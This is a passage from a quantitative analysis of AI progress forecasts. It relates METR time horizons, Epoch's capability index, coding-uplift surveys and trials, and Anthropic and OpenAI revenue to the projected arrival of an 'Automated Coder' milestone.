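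Six single benchmarks predicted time horizon better than the combined score did, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the combined score. Even with the larger overlap, only about ten models were left to test the line fitted to the combined score. Capability and horizon also both rise with release date, so some of the fit would have appeared even if neither measure were much use for predicting the other.

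The fitted line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is capability in the paper's raw units. The table applies it to five models and compares the results with METR's measurements.

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR, original tasks | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
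| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula's time horizon estimates are within a factor of 1.5 for the OpenAI models but too low for both Claude models, by more than a factor of two for Opus 4. This fits the tendency of Claude models to do better at long computer tasks than expected from their general scores.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 raw units a year in the paper's data. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6 months, which is 4.1. (The paper's main text says around five months, but its own footnote has the same calculation and gives four.)

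Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028, when capability would be about 4.4, and reported a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. The published 17 weeks is close to the formula only if a week means 168 hours, so the horizon corresponds to a project of about a year for someone working 40 hours a week.

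### Does five points per doubling still hold?

Epoch AI proposed its rule of thumb of 5 ECI points per doubling when it launched the index. Later results allow two rough checks of it.

One check on the rate of 5 index points per doubling of the time horizon compares two models' scores and horizons. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition and has a horizon of 214 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 in the November version of the index. At 5 points per doubling, the 19-point difference is 3.8 doublings, which predicts a horizon of about 50 hours for Astra. METR puts it at a working week, or about 40 hours. That horizon implies 5.4 points per doubling, or 4.6 with Astra's earlier score of 166.

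The other estimate uses growth rates. If ECI rises by 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to a rise of 4.2 points.

The rule has held up well, and any value from 4 to 5.5 points is reasonable. The checks are not fully independent, because METR's horizons are now an input to ECI. The two horizons also come from different sets of tasks. For Fable 5.2, which has an ECI of 174, the rule gives a time horizon of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

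### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues connect time horizon to effective compute directly, without an index of capability in between. Their link between horizon growth and compute growth depends on an equation for how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant λ says how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

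If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic quality settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. If it grew faster, the easy ideas would run out sooner and its growth would slow. When training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate. Time horizon also grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, so it must have risen by a fixed percentage for each 1% increase in effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of the horizon in the model.

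As an invented but realistic example, suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, and the horizon doubles every seven months. If both growth rates halve on a logarithmic scale, compute grows 2.1-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.9-fold. Effective compute then grows 4-fold a year instead of 16-fold, and the horizon takes 14 months to double.

The theory predicts that log horizon is linear in log training compute within a family of models built with the same algorithms, and that the slope is the same in every family. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own intercept, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation.

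The slight flattening for the largest models may come partly from Meta training every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which uses extra compute inefficiently. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the figure rose to 95%. They don't consider two families conclusive evidence, and the result also fits other theories.

Under OpenAI's spending projections, the model forecasts delays, such as AI completing month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates, because AI reaches these harder milestones later and more of the time before them falls in the slow period.

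These dates now look too late because they start from a doubling time of seven months, while the recent one is 3.6 months. Astra's time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. At the recent pace, two more doublings would bring the horizon to about a month of work (roughly 170 hours) in spring 2027, before the slowdown projected for about 2028. If that pace lasted until the start of 2028, the horizon would by then be about five months of work, and the slowdown would delay only milestones beyond that.

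The faster pace is also a problem for the theory, because the derivation relies heavily on the assumption of steady horizon growth, which no longer fits the data well. The theory can account for a speed-up if growth in compute or algorithmic progress also sped up. Otherwise, the percentage it treats as fixed must have varied. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. The result stays the same if their number grows in step with compute, but a compute slowdown slows progress less if the workforce keeps growing at its old rate.

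### A straight line or an upward bend

If each doubling of the time horizon takes the same increase in log effective compute, log horizon plotted against log effective compute is a straight line. If each doubling takes a smaller increase than the one before, the line bends upward, and the horizon can become infinite at a finite level of capability. The AI Futures Project's model allows for either case.

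The argument for a bend is based on how people work. Someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, but going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires planning and keeping track of what has already been tried. If AI acquires such skills in a similar order, later doublings of the time horizon should be easier.

A simple model of errors supports the same conclusion. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins the task. Each halving of that chance doubles the time horizon, so if every halving is equally hard, the horizon plotted on a log scale against capability is a straight line. But an agent that learns to notice and repair its own mistakes could bring the chance of a fatal one close to zero, and the length of a task would then hardly affect whether the agent completes it.

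Advocates of a bend can also point to the trend over time. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

METR prefers an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola did. That comparison is weak evidence now, because most of the acceleration appears in later models.

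The time horizon can start growing faster over time without its relationship to capability changing. *METR Time Horizons* notes that horizon growth rose from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year around the start of 2024, and that ECI began to rise about twice as fast at about the same time. Before the change, the horizon doubled every seven months and ECI grew by 6 to 8 points a year, so each doubling corresponded to 3.5 to 4.7 ECI points. Since then, each doubling has corresponded to about 4.2 points. The log of the time horizon therefore looks linear in ECI, and it should look equally linear in log effective compute if ECI is itself linear in log effective compute.

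The choice of tasks can also create or hide a bend. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though many of the models were the same. Frontier models crossed Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in 2023 and 2024, when a small gain in capability produced a large gain in horizon. Growth in horizon should have slowed after that, but it didn't, which suggests that underlying progress in those skills sped up, though again not that horizon bends against capability.

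On balance, the data give little reason to prefer a bend over a straight line in ECI. They can't rule out a gentle bend, though, because it would make almost no difference over the range METR has measured. The next table compares the two, starting from a horizon of 40 hours at an ECI of 169. In the straight-line column, each doubling of the horizon takes 5 ECI points. In the other column, the number of points needed per doubling starts at about 5 and falls by 10% with each doubling. The 10% is made up for illustration.

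| Horizon | ECI needed, straight line | ECI needed, upward bend |
|---|---|---|
| One month (170 hours) | 179 | 179 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 197 | 191 |
| Ten years | 214 | 200 |
| A hundred years | 230 | 205 |
| Infinite | Never | 219 |

The two curves match for the next two doublings. If capability rises 14 points a year, they reach a one-year horizon five months apart and a hundred-year horizon nearly two years apart.

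### The horizon of an Automated Coder

Forecasters who use this curve to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive have to choose the time horizon it would need, and nobody has a good way to choose it. The milestone depends on work that METR's tasks mostly leave out. The tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR compares their difficulty to what a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project would face. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

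The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a wide gap between inferred and real time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI models' horizons on employees' own tasks with those inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, where the real horizon was about nine minutes.

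High success rates are hard to reach on tasks that nobody has screened. If 15% of the tasks employees hand over are impossible or too vague to complete, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses two objections: that some tasks are impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies. The factor of 40 therefore probably overstates how much worse the models are at doable work, but it is hard to explain away entirely.

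If the gap stayed at a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings, forecasters could allow for it by assuming that real work lags METR's tasks by about 19 months at the current pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the lag will grow, and forecasters would need a different number of ECI points per doubling for real work. Four months of data from one company is too little to estimate that number.

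A forecaster could allow for the gap by requiring a very long horizon on METR's tasks, such as ten or a hundred years. No one will ever time people on tasks that long, so the requirement can't be checked against experience. Any finite horizon may also be too short, if programmers contribute judgment or knowledge of the company that longer self-contained tasks never test. On the straight line, raising the requirement from one year to a hundred delays the milestone by 2.4 years at 14 ECI points a year, and if the requirement is infinite, the milestone never arrives. On the curve that bends upward, the same change delays the milestone by one year, and the horizon becomes infinite only two years after it reaches one year.

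## Coding uplift as a function of capability

Coding uplift and the Automated Coder milestone both concern an AI company's own programmers, so it is easier to guess what uplift would accompany the milestone than what time horizon would. However, today's uplift is much harder to measure than today's time horizon.

### What counts as uplift

A coding uplift of 2 means that AI helps a company's coding as much as having every programmer work twice as fast without it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, applies the same measure to everything employees do, including meetings and thinking, and calls it serial labor acceleration. People often report other measures, such as how many extra employees AI is worth or how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and both of these tend to be higher.

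The extra-time measure overestimates uplift because people take on different work once AI makes it quick to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from April 2026, when Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have done the work without AI, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's usual output.

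Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question's wording.

Coding uplift is also different from the speed of AI research, which involves choosing experiments and interpreting them, and from the speed of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well. Greenblatt's rough formula is

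speed of AI research = (labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45

If employees became four times as fast and compute stayed the same, research would go about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster employees would not affect, so overall AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers a labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

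Anthropic estimates in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40x, about ten times what its staff reported, whereas Greenblatt's formula gives a more than fivefold increase in pace at 40x. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it disagrees with Greenblatt about how uplift affects the pace of research or just doesn't take the staff's numbers literally.

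### Why forecasters subtract 1

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is uplift minus 1. At an uplift of 1.25, AI adds a quarter of what programmers would produce alone, and at 2 it adds as much as they would produce alone. As uplift rises from 1.25 to 2, AI's contribution quadruples, while uplift grows only 1.6-fold.

The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1 rather than uplift itself, which changes the forecast a lot. Suppose uplift rose from 1.25 to 2 in ten months. If uplift minus 1 keeps doubling every five months, uplift reaches 20 after another 21 months. If uplift itself keeps growing 1.6-fold every ten months, it takes 49 months to reach 20. Extended backwards, this slower curve falls below 1 less than five months before its starting point, which oddly implies that earlier AI slowed programmers down, and that weaker AI slowed them down more.

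### What experiments have found

The best evidence would come from randomly deciding when programmers may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, and again from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in time per task, and the table's last column converts these into uplift.

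| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR also thinks they underestimate the effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more of them to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

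The trial data can partly show how large this bias might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The largest speed-up for any one developer was 25%. So the bias runs in the direction METR suspects, but the missing tasks would have to differ from the included ones far more than the included ones differ from each other for the true uplift to have been 2.

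The participants were not employees of AI companies, and better coding tools have come out since. As AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it, so a series of such trials would probably understate both the level of uplift and its growth.

### What staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its own technical staff several times.

| Survey | Staff | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5x |
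| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 | Median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Median and geometric mean about 4x |

The AI Futures Project measures growth in coding uplift from the Sonnet 4.5 survey to the Mythos Preview one. The starting estimate rests on very little data. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that six of the seven people gave numbers: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x, but the geometric mean of the multipliers, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, is 1.35x.

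The survey groups also differed. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 staff who most used Claude Code, its coding agent. The Opus 4.6 estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, according to figures a commenter quotes under the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Their mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the stronger model. A few enthusiasts can evidently move these averages more than a new model does. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on the Opus 4.6 survey, which covered 16 people, to judge that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

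The Mythos Preview poll was larger and used a better question, which was about output on projects that people would have been working on anyway. Anthropic still expects the true uplift to have been somewhat below 4x. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that it was 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering.

There are good reasons to discount such reports. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both were overstating the value of what they produced.

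METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5- to 13-fold for seven technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats those figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because people choose which tasks to give to AI.

### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies for researchers' overall output. The simplest version of the argument assumes that

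researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is 2.83, even if AI gives no help with anything else.

This formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa also tried production functions that vary how easily extra code can replace other research work. An elasticity of substitution of 1 reproduces the simple formula. Below 1, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, and above 1, it can replace that work more readily.

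| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

Researcher uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or 7.4. If code and other work depend on each other, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code in less time, which frees up time for other work. But the coding speed-up ranges from about 5 to 23, so the method is much less informative about it, and it is the quantity the AI Futures Project wants to extrapolate.

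Kwa gets a lower researcher uplift of 2.33–2.66 by assuming that AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers added 1.22–2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. A correction of 1.83 for these extra lines lowers Kwa's range to 1.84–2.08.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks Kwa's conclusion is too strong to rest on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, real code output rose only about 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives a researcher uplift of 1.6. The result depends just as much on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of what people found reasonable. If researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI, uplift is below 2 even if every line counts at full value. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is therefore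 plausible but highly uncertain.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to uplift. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that even a 90% share is less impressive than it sounds, because engineers' productivity would rise by much less.

### The three-parameter model

The simple model in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* needs only the present uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus 1, and the uplift at which AI would count as an Automated Coder:

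months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses medians of 2x for the starting uplift, five months for the doubling time of uplift minus 1, and 20x for the final uplift. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, this takes about 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028.

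Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift is a compromise between METR's trials, Anthropic's 4x and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. The 20x is reduced from 32x, the median of the project's full model. The full model doesn't account for the possibility that an AI could meet the definition of an Automated Coder while still being less efficient than people at some coding tasks.

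The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Alternative | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 21 |
| Present uplift | 2x | 1.04x | 44 |
| | | 1.2x | 33 |
| | | 4x | 13 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 2 months | 8 |
| | | 3.5 months | 15 |
| | | 10 months | 42 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 20x | 10x | 16 |
| | | 32x | 25 |
| | | 100x | 33 |

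The forecast is proportional to the doubling time, so a 50% error in the doubling time makes the forecast 50% too long or too short. Present uplift and the threshold affect the forecast only logarithmically, so even a threshold of 100x, five times Kokotajlo's, adds just a year. Uncertainty about present uplift matters more, because the evidence is so poor that uplift minus 1 could be anywhere from 0.04 to 3, a factor of 75.

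Someone who distrusts staff surveys would probably both lower the estimate of present uplift and lengthen the doubling time. With an uplift of 1.2x and a doubling time of seven months, the milestone is 46 months away. With 4x and 3.5 months, which are roughly the survey figures taken at face value, it is nine months away.

### What the capability axis adds

From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings, in seven months, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's internal version of ECI. If uplift depends on capability, staff would have reported 4x about five months later had progress stayed on trend. The 3.6 doublings therefore correspond to about 12 months of ordinary progress. The AI Futures Project gets a corrected doubling time of about 3.5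 months.

The correction depends on how accurately the lead was measured. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, and the model's score has wide error bars. The doubling time is 2.5 months if the model's true lead was two months, and 4.2 months if it was eight.

The choice of surveys matters about as much. Anthropic's August 2025 survey had 132 respondents, nearly as many as the Mythos Preview poll, and found a self-reported productivity boost of 50%. Going from 1.5x to 4x takes only 2.6 doublings of that boost. With the same five-month correction, each doubling takes about five months, which is Kokotajlo's median. The two surveys were worded differently, but this comparison seems at least as reasonable as one that starts from six people.

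METR's survey gives a slower rate for a broader group. Its median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025 and reported 2x a year later, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. Respondents forecast only 2.5x for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. Memories and forecasts are weak evidence, but all three numbers come from the same people answering the same question.

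Unlike the surveys, counts of merged code don't rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic's merged code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. The increase over the old level had a doubling time of under two months at first, around when staff got Mythos Preview, and then about five and a half months. As in the surveys, the arrival of one strong model probably explains part of the early growth.

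Kokotajlo's inputs also convert to ECI points. If ECI rises 15 points a year, a doubling time of five months corresponds to 6.25 points per doubling. This puts the Automated Coder at an ECI of about 188, about 27 points above the August 2026 level of 161.

The ECI record has since jumped to 174. Extrapolating by date gives an uplift of about 2.5x in early November, while extrapolating by ECI gives about 5x. At 15 ECI points a year, the remaining 14 points would take until autumn 2027 instead of May 2028. A staff survey that repeated the Mythos Preview question could help show which estimate is closer. The ECI extrapolation could easily be too fast, because one high score may be partly luck and programmers need time to learn to use a new model.

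Uplift also depends on tools. Four of the seven people in the Sonnet 4.5 survey credited most of their gain to Claude Code rather than to the improved model. Most respondents to the Opus 4.5 survey would rather have lost access to that model than to Claude Code. If uplift grew partly because staff adopted a good tool for the first time, the surveys overstate how much uplift each further ECI point will add.

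A constant bias in self-reports would distort forecasts less than a growing one. If staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by a factor of three, the doubling time is still right, but a reported 4x is really 2x, and a forecast starting from 4x would be about eight months too early. But the bias may well grow as AI makes more low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. Suppose the 1.25x for Sonnet 4.5 was accurate and Greenblatt's 1.75x was right for Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 then only tripled over 12 months of ordinary progress, so it doubled every seven or eight months. Starting from 2x, the Automated Coder would be about 32 months away instead of 21.

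### The share of coding that AI can do

The AI Futures Project's full model treats coding as a range of tasks, some much harder to automate than others. The share of these tasks that AI can do rises with log effective compute along a logistic curve, the same S shape as in the ECI formula.

A simplified version explains why uplift minus 1 should grow exponentially. Suppose AI does a share f of coding at no cost in human time, and programmers have to do the rest. Then

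uplift = 1 / (1 − f), so uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

If AI does a fraction f of the work, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so it is 2 when AI does half the work and 20 when it does 95%. If f follows a logistic curve in log effective compute that levels off at 100%, then uplift minus 1, which equals f/(1 − f), is exactly exponential in log effective compute. It is also exponential in ECI if ECI is linearly related to log effective compute. The full model includes other factors, such as the compute that AI programmers use, but its uplift trend is also roughly exponential while the milestone is still far off.

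The project sets the curve's ceiling above 100%, because at exactly 100% some important tasks would always remain for people, which it considers unrealistic. With the higher ceiling, AI becomes able to do everything at a finite level of capability, and each doubling of uplift minus 1 on the way there takes a smaller gain in capability than the last. The table compares a ceiling of 100% with an invented one of 105%. Both columns start from an uplift of 2 at an ECI of 161, where uplift minus 1 doubles every 6.25 points.

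| Uplift | Share of coding automated | ECI, ceiling of 100% | ECI, ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 161 | 161 |
| 5 | 80% | 174 | 173 |
| 10 | 90% | 181 | 179 |
| 20 | 95% | 188 | 183 |
| 100 | 99% | 202 | 188 |
| Unlimited | 100% | Never | 190 |

Calibrating the full model's curve takes three pieces of information. The first is the present uplift, which shows how far up the curve AI is now. The second is an assumption about how task difficulty is spread out, which determines whether AI masters most tasks at about the same capability or leaves a long tail of hard ones. The third is the capability at which AI can do all the coding. When forecasting from time horizon or revenue, the project uses one of those trends to set this level. When forecasting from uplift, it instead enters the rate at which uplift minus 1 is currently growing, and the model calculates the level that fits.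 In the simplified version, if uplift minus 1 doubled every 4 points instead of every 6.25, AI would reach full automation at an ECI of about 180 instead of 190.

A commenter on the project's post questioned whether a speed-up can identify the Automated Coder at all, since a company that still depended on its programmers for something would keep them no matter how fast AI made them. In the table, an uplift of 20 leaves 5% of coding undone. The company would still need its programmers if that 5% were essential and AI couldn't do it even badly. With a ceiling of 105%, full automation comes seven ECI points after an uplift of 20, or about half a year later, but a longer tail of hard tasks could delay it much more.

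The present data provide little evidence about the coding work that is hardest to automate. If 10% of coding could never be automated, uplift could never exceed 10, but its growth from 1.25 to 2 would look almost the same as it would without that limit. Anthropic staff who tested Mythos Preview said its main weaknesses included handling ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the company's priorities, exercising judgment and checking results. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, thinks the uplift trend could slow if models' reasoning about what is true and their alignment with what people want improve more slowly than their technical skill.

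Anthropic's usage data give some reason to expect a shorter tail. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether those sessions succeeded. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, so the figure doesn't cover work they don't yet trust an AI to do.

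## Revenue and economic output as functions of capability

Revenue is easier to measure than coding uplift because companies have to count it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added revenue as another way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than uplift or time horizon, and the project gives it less weight than uplift.

### The revenue curve

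In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the project models the annualized revenue of the leading model developer as an exponential function of ECI:

revenue = present revenue × 10^((ECI − present ECI)/15)

The figure of 15 comes from past data, in which revenue grew tenfold with every 15-point rise in ECI. Plotted against effective compute, the same curve is a power law. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in revenue needs 30 points, which takes two years if ECI rises by 15 points a year and three years if it rises by 10. Revenue grows tenfold a year in the first case and 4.6-fold in the second.

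Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon, and their median estimates of present growth are 5- to 7-fold a year. They chose these lower numbers rather than simply extending the curve relating revenue to ECI, to allow for causes of growth that the curve leaves out, such as a rising share of compute used to serve customers. They also doubt that revenue would be exactly exponential in ECI even if those other causes stayed constant. With ECI rising by 15 points a year, their medians amount to a tenfold rise in revenue for every 18 to 21 points.

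To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, each forecaster also has to guess how much revenue the leading company would have at that point. The forecast dates imply a rough figure. Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, one month earlier than the model's, and Kokotajlo writes that the three methods gave basically the same answer. From August 2026 to December 2027, growth of 5- to 7-fold a year would multiply revenue by about 8 to 13. Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year in August 2026, so the implied threshold is roughly $600 billion to $900 billion, or more if AI speeds up its own development in the meantime. An error in this guess changes the forecast date fairly little. If revenue grows sixfold a year, tripling the threshold delays the milestone by about seven months.

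### What the revenue figures show

Until October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's revenue mainly from company announcements and leaks. Anthropic then filed a prospectus for a public share offering and amended it twice in November with newer figures.

Most of the announcements give run-rate revenue, an estimate of what the company would earn in a year at its current pace. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot. The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. These customers supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue this year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

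The table lists the run rate and the highest ECI score at each date. The two 2024 revenue figures come from InterCapital, an investment firm. The end-of-2025 figure comes from an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026), and the last revenue figure comes from the second amendment to the prospectus. The first ECI value is read from Epoch AI's trend line, and the others are Epoch AI's published scores for individual models.

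| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Highest ECI | ECI points per tenfold rise since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | About 128 | |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 143 | 14 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 154 | 12 |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 166 | 13 |

Anthropic's revenue has risen slightly faster than the 15-point rule implies, but the difference is within the error of the scores. For example, the last row uses GPT-6 Astra's original score of 166. With its November score of 169, the row would show 16 points instead of 13.

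The rule works much less well over shorter periods. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts Anthropic's run rate at $4 billion in July 2025. Splitting 2025 at that point gives 8 ECI points per tenfold rise in run rate for the first half of the year and 18 for the second.

A bigger problem is that the curve is supposed to describe the leading developer, and for much of this period that was OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. For Anthropic, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $16,956 million for the same quarter and $1,382 million a year before. Over that year, record ECI rose by 12.5 points, from GPT-5's 150 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5. (Each model held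 the record for most of its quarter.)

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 12-fold | 11 |
| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion | $10 billion | Nearly 3-fold | 27 |
| Whichever company earned more | About $3.5 billion | $17.0 billion | 5-fold | 18 |
| Both companies together | About $4.9 billion | $27.0 billion | 5.5-fold | 17 |

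Anthropic's revenue grew so fast partly because the company gained ground on OpenAI. It can't keep doing that for long, because it already earns well over half of the two companies' combined revenue. Fitting the curve to Anthropic alone treats the gain on OpenAI as an effect of capability. Revenue for the leading company, or for the two combined, grew at about the low end of the project's medians. So 17 or 18 points per tenfold rise in revenue looks like a better starting value than 15, although it is based on a single year of data.

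Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 4.6-fold growth a year. In October the run rate rose by 14%, equivalent to 4.9-fold a year. Both annual rates are just below the 5- to 7-fold range that the project chose in August.

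The slowdown is roughly what the curve would predict, because record ECI also rose slowly over the summer. It gained only 3.5 points between 9 June and the end of September, which implies 1.7-fold revenue growth under the 15-point rule. Anthropic's run rate grew about 1.5-fold between May and the end of September. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practical use relative to its rivals' models, including unpopular releases in the Opus series. It also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but October's pace, equivalent to 48% a quarter, was barely faster than the third quarter's.

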